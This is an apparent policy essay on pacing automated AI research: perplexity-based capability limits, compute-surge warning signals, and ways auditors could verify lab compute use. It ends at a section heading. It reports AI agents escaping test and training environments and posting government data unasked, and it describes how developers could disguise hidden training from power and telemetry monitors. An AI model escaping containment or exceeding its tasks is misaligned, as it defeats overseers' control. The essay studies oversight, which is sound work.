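OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable AI becomes. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

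*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability of each correct token)*

N is the number of tokens. A lower result, which researchers also call the loss, means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

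Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the measure eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

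A capability limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it doesn't weaken when better methods get more out of the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made a similar point in a personal capacity. The employee was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

Anthropic's chief science officer was more sceptical. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures a model after pre-training and therefore misses what it gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage.com lists the figures he gave for several OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

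| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

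Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by adjusting the training mix or the evaluation format to change their loss, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup is the closest of these to the feedback loop but also the hardest to measure. Even loss is difficult to compare between companies because each calculates it with its own code, so for now only the trends are comparable.

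A limit on finished models also does not restrict the compute used for research. A company that reached the limit could keep thousands of AI researchers working on better methods, then use all of those methods at once when the limit rose.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a practical test of slowing down. On August 18, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause covered only some training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Axios described it as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

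OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company had just disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in the future. It later said it had paused after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment.

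In November OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It is therefore technically possible to stop automated AI research quickly, at least if the company running it wants to.

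These pauses are weak evidence about a lasting limit. They were short and voluntary, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. They also applied to training and testing its most capable models, so its staff could presumably keep working on new methods. Even so, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they argue for shared rules for that reason. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting that month.

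Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute. OpenAI could therefore have used more chips to serve customers, which supports the AI Futures Project's assumption that companies could earn money from the compute that a limit takes away from research. But customers might not pay as much if every developer switched its research chips to serving them at the same time.

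### Conditional pacing and its costs

Both compute plans would slow research whether or not a particular project was dangerous. IFP's conditional plan would give companies incentives to move compute and staff to other work only after their automated research crossed a risk threshold.

The condition might make agreement easier. Many people oppose pacing because they doubt that automated research will greatly speed up progress. If they are right, no company will cross the thresholds and the policy will impose little burden. People who expect an explosion would get a commitment to act if one began.

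IFP leaves the hardest choices open, including which activities should count, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how much time policymakers would have to decide. Its version of pacing therefore still needs a rule. The AI Futures Project's 70 and 25 percent minimums could be that rule and take effect when a company crosses the threshold.

IFP sets five tests for the measures it wants in the near term. They should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if the risks never appear. They also should not disadvantage cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that others could misuse. Reserving 70 percent of compute for customers does well on the spread of existing AI. A permanent cap on all research would fail the first test, because it would restrict harmless projects along with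 dangerous ones.

The main drawback of any limit is that it delays benefits that only better AI can provide. If progress were 4.6 times slower for two years, AI at the end would be about as good as it would otherwise have been after five months. A medical discovery that depended on such a model would come about 19 months late, and some patients would die in the meantime.

Whether paced research would still be faster than today's, as IFP expects, depends on the limit. If software progress initially sped up eightfold, which is Forethought's median estimate, a limit that slowed it 4.6-fold would leave it about 1.7 times as fast as now, but a tenfold slowdown would make it slightly slower. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on how strict the limit is and how easily labour replaces compute, so a government would have to adjust the limit after seeing its effects.

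IFP also compares these drawbacks with those of a hasty response. If automated research caused serious harm before the government had a plan, voters might demand a much cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

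## Can a surge in internal compute use warn of acceleration?

A limit that applies only when automated research becomes dangerous needs a signal to trigger it. One candidate is a surge in the compute a developer uses to run its own AI researchers. If AI is taking over research, this compute should grow faster than the developer's other compute use, and research budgets should shift from wages to chips.

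### How the signal works

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 5 percent of it to run AI researchers. A year later it has 200 units and uses 25 percent. Its internal research inference has risen from 5 units to 50, or tenfold. Two changes multiply to give this result:

*growth in internal research inference = growth in total compute × growth in its share*

Total compute doubled, and the share used for internal research inference grew fivefold. Only the growth in the share suggests that AI is taking over research, because a growing company uses more compute for everything. Anthropic's compute spending rises about fourfold a year, so its internal research inference would roughly quadruple each year even if the share stayed the same. But the share alone doesn't show how much AI labour the company has gained, so a useful report would give both total compute and the share.

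### What developers could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, and the effects. Two of them measure this signal directly.

One measure is the distribution of compute usage, meaning the FLOP a company spends on each stage of training, on evaluations, on experiments, on internal inference and on serving customers. Comparing internal with external inference helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If the developer in the example used 50 units for customers at the start and 100 at the end, its internal research inference rose from a tenth of its external inference to half.

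Companies already track their compute use closely to control costs and plan large training runs, so the main work would be sorting that use into categories. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automated classifier to label the jobs staff submit to a cluster and another to label the logs of AI agents. Companies organise their research differently and might sort the same work differently, so trends within one company would be more reliable than comparisons between companies.

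The other metric is the capital share of research spending:

*capital share = compute costs of R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100*

A company that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75 percent. If its compute spending triples while other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90 percent. If compute spending then doubles, the share reaches only about 95 percent, so the metric becomes less sensitive as automation advances.

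The capital share is easy to calculate from accounts that companies already keep for budgets and taxes, but it also rises when a company trains bigger models or pays more for chips. The distribution of compute would show whether the extra money went to training or to AI researchers. The capital share can also stay constant while compute per employee grows rapidly, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. They add that no standard price index fits AI research.

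They also list the data they most want from developers. One item is the share of research spending that goes to inference, and under existing evidence for it they write "No data available."

### Who should see the numbers

Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because rivals could use it to learn how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses that compute. They rate the capital share as moderately sensitive. For both, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could also make rough estimates from public sources.

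IFP would make most of this information public. Its disclosure list has five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, abilities relevant to AI research, each company's own use of automation, risk management and incidents, and documents describing how a company wants its models to behave. Under the third category, companies would publish how they divide compute between tasks, how often people review or correct AI work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They would also publish the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. This ratio is a valuable addition because automated research may use most of its compute on experiments rather than on running the AI researchers.

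IFP argues that the public interest in these company figures outweighs commercial concerns, though it would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs private. It still recommends against requiring companies to publish the figures, and would limit legal mandates to information about risk management. This weakens the plan, because a company could stop publishing when its figures became alarming.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example of a compromise. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

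### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that the whole industry measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute, and it published its own figures for all three. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic's compute figure, 12 percent of R&D compute for AI-driven work, covers one week in July, so it can't show a surge.

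OpenAI has reported that internal coding agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. Growth from such a low base is weak evidence of how much research AI now does. OpenAI's September report also covers staff productivity and the pace of experiments.

The pace of progress has risen much less than measures of activity such as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR believed that much of the speed-up came from AI's help.

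Anthropic had given a slightly more cautious account in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The two statements are compatible because METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when it also had fewer chips, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI.

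A simple formula helps to explain why activity can rise so much more than progress. In a July note on productivity at Anthropic, METR (2026) modelled research as a combination of code and everything else:

*research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β)*

Here β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has risen eightfold. If researchers' other output stays the same, that rise would increase research output 2.8-fold if coding takes half of their time, but only 1.7-fold if it takes a quarter.

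### False alarms

Internal compute use can surge without research speeding up. Before a big product launch, a company's staff and agents may test the product heavily. The company may also install chips for the customers it expects and let its researchers use them until those customers arrive. Internal use would fall back after the launch, so a regulator would need several months of data to tell this kind of surge from one caused by automated research.

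Cheaper chips can also raise internal use, because they make it worthwhile to give agents jobs that nobody would have paid for before. Some agents waste compute by repeating each other's experiments or retrying tasks they can't do. The $23,000 a day that some OpenAI researchers were spending on agents would count in full towards a surge whether or not the agents discovered anything.

An acceleration can also be real but short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which would cause "growth spurts". For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses 50 percent of a chip's potential, AI researchers can at most double its efficiency. Progress would speed up until they approached that limit, then slow down unless they could also improve the other parts.

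### Accelerations that the signal would miss

Missing a real acceleration is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. At Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency gains, a developer could run about six times as many AI researchers on the same chips after two years, with no change in its compute records.

Good research can also use very little compute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), nine Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem while using about $18,000 of compute over 800 combined hours. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic pays that much for compute every 15 seconds. A model with better research judgement could make many such projects succeed without noticeably changing the company's total compute use.

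The share of compute running AI researchers might even fall as research speeds up. When each chip can run more AI researchers, a developer may do best by moving some chips to experiments. In the earlier example, research sped up while the share of compute running AI researchers fell by half. If experiments are the bottleneck, a regulator should watch who designs them as well as how much compute the AI researchers use.

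A company could also record the work of AI researchers as product development or customer service, by mistake or on purpose. The next section covers whether outsiders could detect this.

Acceleration may be hardest to detect when AI research is almost fully automated. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do almost all research tasks while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still held progress back. If AI then took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically with only a small change in the metrics.

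### How early the warning would come

Many of these metrics are lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they record automation that has already happened. Compute use could still give some warning of faster progress, since a new method usually needs testing and training before it improves a finished model.

Ordinary reporting schedules might be too slow to make use of that warning. In the toy model where AI software efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, suppose a company publishes quarterly figures one month after each quarter ends. Efficiency would already have risen about fivefold by the first report in month four, and about 150-fold by the second in month seven. A regulator facing such a fast acceleration would need continuous data, or at least monthly reports.

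Tests of what models can do give an earlier warning than a surge in compute use, because a model usually has to be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it. But many of the tests are becoming too easy for the models. Anthropic noted in June that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

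### Which measures to combine

felipecalerof thinks no single measurement is best for detecting a software intelligence explosion. He would combine the share of compute that goes to running AI for internal research with estimates of how much more productive AI makes researchers, and with the growth of scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Faster growth in scores is not enough by itself to show a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, well before AI agents did much research. A compute surge together with faster progress would be much better evidence, because it would include both the likely cause and its effect.

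A more direct measure of software progress is how much less compute a company needs each year to reach the same score. It would detect acceleration that comes from better ideas, which compute records miss. However, a company might have to train extra models to measure it well, and the result would not show how much of the gain came from AI.

Surveys of researchers can help answer that question, but they are unreliable. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

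It is also unclear how large a productivity gain would be alarming. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If the observed gain were fourfold, Anthropic's estimate would imply that researchers had to work 40 times as fast to double the pace. The post's own guess is that they would have to work about five times as fast, and its reading of the AI Futures Project's model puts the figure at about eight. A trigger based on productivity could therefore be set far too high or too low.

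Combining measures reduces both false alarms and missed accelerations if the measures' errors are independent. Suppose each of three measures has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real acceleration. A rule that raises an alarm only when at least two of the three do would have about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detection. The real improvement would be smaller, because a single event, such as the release of a better coding model, could push up all three.

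### Trigger levels

The most specific proposal comes from Tom Davidson in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). He would treat AI as highly dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 12 months in that period, it would halve every four months at the faster pace, falling to an eighth in a year. He thinks this would probably require AI that can do more than three quarters of research tasks.

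Waiting for a threefold speed-up would be risky, so Davidson proposes two earlier warning signs. The first is that software advances as much within 18 months as it used to in three years, and AI is plausibly the cause. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress within six months is enough. Companies would check for this sign every two months. The second sign covers a sudden acceleration, which might go from twofold to threefold too quickly for the first sign to help. A company would give each new model, say, ten research tasks. If the model could not do five of them by itself, the company could argue that a sudden acceleration was very unlikely.

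Under the proposal, a company that saw either sign would pause development unless it had strong protections. These include security good enough to keep a government from stealing its models, safeguards against AI systems corrupting their successors, and an outside organisation that approves major decisions. Davidson calls the proposal a rough research note.

Recent figures are close enough to the first sign to make careful measurement urgent. Multiplying Epoch AI's 90 percent acceleration by METR's doubling at Anthropic gives almost four times the pace before April 2024. But the two figures measure different things, and both include gains from additional compute, while Davidson counts only software. Estimates of software progress alone are too far apart to show whether the first sign has appeared. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the full range of methods, one of 3.5-fold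 a year and the other of tenfold. Doubling the slower pace would mean 3.5-fold every six months, or about 12-fold a year, so the gap between the estimates is nearly as large as the speed-up a company would be trying to detect.

Chan and colleagues summarise the thresholds for automated research in developers' safety policies. These thresholds are based on what a model can do or how fast progress becomes, not on internal compute use. Anthropic's refers to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

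Anthropic and OpenAI also had not proposed values at which the metrics they published in 2026 would lead to limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Outsiders therefore don't know, for example, whether Anthropic would change anything if Claude led 50 percent of its research.

Choosing such a value is difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which one AI researcher objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. They propose a trigger based instead on whether people still understand the research. Auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the responsible staff to explain it without AI help. If the staff couldn't explain it, development of that work would stop until they could. If one in ten audits at a company would fail, 22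 audits would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has tried this at a leading developer, and AI progress could accelerate even if a team understood its work perfectly.

Someone also has to act on the warning. The automatic circuit breakers that felipecalerof suggests would avoid slow government decisions. But a breaker that wrongly stopped research because of a product launch would be expensive, and companies would lobby to raise its threshold after the first mistake. To limit that cost, a compute surge could trigger only an investigation, and any limit would require evidence of faster software progress.

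IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, to draft risk thresholds and responses to them in advance, with advice from the companies. Crossing a threshold would not automatically move resources out of automated research, and IFP is not asking the government or the companies to commit to such a move yet.

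## Can outsiders check how a lab uses its compute?

An auditor who enforces a limit on research compute has to confirm how much compute the developer has and what the developer used it for. Chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity bills can help confirm the total. The uses are much harder to confirm, because doing research and serving customers can look identical to anyone monitoring the chips.

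### Subtracting the customers

The simplest check, proposed by felipecalerof, is to subtract the compute used for customer inference from the lab's total. Customers' bills provide a fairly independent record of how many tokens they bought. However, the auditor has to convert tokens into chips, and the developer knows the conversion rate much better than anyone else.

Suppose a developer with a million chips reports that customers kept 700,000 of them busy, with each chip producing 500 tokens per second. If each chip actually produces 600, the same requests need only about 583,000 chips, and the developer has another 117,000 for research. The AI Futures Project's minimums would leave 50,000 chips for ordinary research, so an error in the reported rate could let the developer use more than three times that many. An auditor could measure the rate on a sample of chips, but would have to measure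 it again for each new model and major software update.

The calculation also can't show whether the customers were real, because free use produces no billing records and a friendly company could buy tokens on the developer's behalf.

An advantage of subtraction is that the auditor only has to recognise work done for customers. If the developer can't show that a job served a customer, the job counts as research. This discourages vague labels, but it also penalises the developer by counting idle chips and internal work, such as payroll, as research.

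### Why classification is hard

In reinforcement learning, a model might write 64 solutions to a programming problem so that a program can grade them. This uses the chips in the same way as serving a paying customer. Only the later update to the model looks like training, and the developer can run it in another building. Producing synthetic data is even harder to recognise because it involves only inference. An AI agent that reads logs and writes code for research also looks much like a customer's coding agent.

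Some compute becomes research only because of how its output is used later. If a developer runs a model to serve a customer, then trains on the saved conversation a month later, the same computation has also produced training data. No measurement of the chips during the conversation could reveal this.

A single experiment can also serve both safety and capabilities. For example, research on making models follow instructions more reliably could make them both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and the next section covers its plan to rely on publication instead of classifying research as one or the other. Finally, a developer can pay another company to do the work, which keeps it out of the developer's own records.

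The proposed accounting rules avoid some of these problems by classifying compute according to where its output goes. Under felipecalerof's broad rule, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and AI researchers all count, whatever the chips appear to be doing, and so does work the developer buys from others. An auditor could enforce the AI Futures Project's bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on customer data by tracing each new model's training data back to its source. That is easier than judging a researcher's intentions, because the training data exists as files. But an auditor can't trace ideas this way, since an employee who notices a weakness while reading customers' conversations can design an experiment around it without copying anything.

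### Records and whistleblowers

A developer's own records are the cheapest evidence and are available now. An auditor can compare the logs of jobs on each cluster with invoices, power bills and the company's accounts. Consistent records don't prove that every job was labeled correctly, but falsifying all of them would take many people, any of whom could report it. The AI Futures Project thinks that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how a developer divides its compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. These measures would also expose few of the company's secrets.

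Employees need legal protection to come forward. IFP notes that California's SB 53 protects employees who report automated research that they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. It might not protect an employee who reports that a company has exceeded a voluntary limit. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protections for employees who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations and dangers to the public.

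Automation weakens this method, though. If a few people supervise thousands of AI researchers, few people know what those researchers are doing.

### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who works inside the company can read the code behind an unexplained job and ask the person responsible what it was for. No meter can do that, so embedded auditors are the best available answer to the classification problem. They are also the most intrusive, because they might see the methods a developer most wants to hide from rivals. An AI inspector could reduce this risk. IFP describes one that would examine a company's records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, and the technology is immature.

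METR has some of the most relevant experience. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in its Frontier Risk Report, and a METR employee who ran the process described it on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The companies answered a questionnaire. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could see all the information behind the report.

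METR has also gone beyond questionnaires. One of its employees spent three weeks embedded in a company looking for weaknesses, and had to keep his findings even from his own manager. The AI Futures Project says that METR has had access to Anthropic's systems similar to an Anthropic employee's. A compute audit would need at least that much access, because an auditor has to know what ordinary training looks like to notice an oddly labelled job.

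More companies will soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed to several:

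| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

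These five commitments are voluntary, and none mentions compute. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They could become a starting point for compute audits, but a company could presumably refuse to share its compute records.

### Proof from software

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which program ran, a process called attestation. If auditors have approved the software that serves customers, they can check the signature to confirm that it ran, without seeing the model or the customers' messages. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that let a company prove it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data.

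The AI Futures Project thinks an AI company would find these methods hard to defeat without physically tampering with its own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely. Nvidia already offers a version of the sealed area, called Confidential Computing, but IFP says verification needs something more robust.

Even perfect attestation would prove only which program ran. The approved program would answer requests from AI researchers as well as customers, so auditors would also need to connect each request to a real customer.

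### Reading the work from power use

Several recent papers try to identify what chips are doing from the electricity they use. Training has a distinctive pattern in which the chips calculate at high power, then use less power while they exchange results. In a large run, this repeats about once a second. At the end of each step, the chips update the model, which never happens during inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the counters built into each chip, which record power draw and other activity. This adds almost no overhead, but the developer controls the software that reports the readings and could use it to forge them. A reliable version would need protected counters, signed messages and monitoring software that the developer can't replace.

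An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead simulated a meter that measures a whole data centre. All three papers also tested developers who try to disguise their training:

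| Paper | Main result | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Detects training with 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 percent |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Separates training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy | 48–88 percent, or at least 98 percent with an additional test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detects at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes | 27 percent within five minutes, 87 percent within a day |

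In the first two papers, the disguise that is hardest to detect mixes small updates to a model into a stream of ordinary inference. In the simulated data centre, the hardest one to detect varies the amount of work in each training step, which hides the regular rhythm. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested made training 28 to 69 percent slower, and in a small-scale test the uneven steps required about 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

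These methods suit a ban on large training runs much better than a limit on research compute. They distinguish training from inference, but automated AI researchers run on inference, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of inference. The simulated meter looks for one dominant run that draws 90 percent of the power for AI work and treats smaller runs as background, but a developer's research may consist of thousands of these smaller runs.

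A different test comes closer to what an auditor needs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier records the electrical signature of the work the developer has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the chip does anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. The test detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, though a verifier could monitor a random sample instead.

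The developer can sabotage the test while the verifier records the signature. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work made one disguise undetectable, and no alarm revealed the problem. Someone would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later run hidden training on purpose to check that the alarm still works. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, while a real developer serves many models and would have to record the signature of each. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. If AI researchers used the same model as customers, their work might not trigger an alarm.

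Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computation a chip has done. The energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use simpler arithmetic that runs faster. If the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows how the chips were operating, the amount of hidden work that cannot be ruled out falls to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions. That is still more than the 5 percent share that the AI Futures Project would leave for ordinary research.

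### Network taps

Auditors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that calculates a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor stores these fingerprints instead of the data, which stays with the company.

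Later, the auditor picks some fingerprints at random. The company must send the matching data to a secure facility, which can re-run the declared work and check the results without showing the auditor any secrets. If the company has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The device also rewrites unused parts of each message and adjusts its timing, because the company could hide information in either.

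The taps would make it hard to get results out of the data centre, though they would not prevent secret work inside it. They therefore protect better against hidden models than against hidden research, because a large model can take up a terabyte or more, while a discovery about how to train one might fit in a sentence that an employee can remember.

The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The full system would also need a way to repeat AI computations exactly, which is difficult, and inspectors to make sure no data leaves by another route.

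### Data centres that allow only inference

The most restrictive approach is to alter a data centre so that its chips can serve a model but not train one. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would be a first step. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider this one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because it works with existing technology and requires little access to the company's secrets.

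Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips can hinder training while still allowing inference, because training across many groups requires far more communication. Suppose 10,000 chips each produce 500 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. A connection of 160 megabits per second, which many homes have, could carry all their output. Sharing a single update to a model with a trillion parameters might involve 2 terabytes of data, which would take more than a day over the same connection. A training run needs many thousands of updates. Better methods for training with little communication would make the limit less effective.

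Slow connections prove only that a group of chips is not part of a large training run. Researchers could still run small experiments within the group, and earlier sections showed how much they can learn from eight chips. To prevent these experiments, engineers would need a way to block training altogether. The AI Futures Project calls this inference-only retrofitting and wants it ready before countries negotiate an agreement.

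Even then, the chips could run AI researchers, generate synthetic data and produce the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The resulting text would easily fit through the slow connection. An inference-only data centre would therefore limit research only if auditors also checked who was using it.

### Domestic checks and checks between rivals

Within one country, the weaker methods may be good enough. A government can demand records, question employees under oath and punish executives who lie. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors backed by the government to be sufficient, and recommends choosing them and negotiating their access in advance.

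Rival states can't rely on each other's courts or employees. A government is far more able than a company to tamper with chips, interfere with suppliers or pressure witnesses, so software running on its hardware is much harder to trust. The two sides would also have to agree on auditors, whom each might suspect of spying. Either side could also have secret data centres outside the agreement, a problem that a later section covers.

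If governments needed an agreement before better tools were ready, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country might temporarily have to switch off most of its AI chips. In its plan for a longer agreement, the United States and China would let each other see nearly all AI research. The METR employee writing on Planned Obsolescence thinks this would make checking compliance almost trivial but would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead.

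Better tools will take time to develop. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and no organisation is responsible for having the technology ready in time. IFP recommends an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry. It would fund research, provide hardware for testing and build a fully verifiable data centre. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

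The consortium would also run a contest in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

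## Would a limit also slow safety research?

One objection to limiting research compute is that automated AI researchers could also make AI safer. They could work on alignment (making AI pursue intended goals), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and monitoring, all of which use compute. If a limit slows this work as much as other AI research, society gets more time but makes less progress on safety each month. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to use the time gained from slower development for safety research. Whether companies could do that depends on how much compute safety research needs and how much the limit leaves for it.

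### How much compute safety work uses

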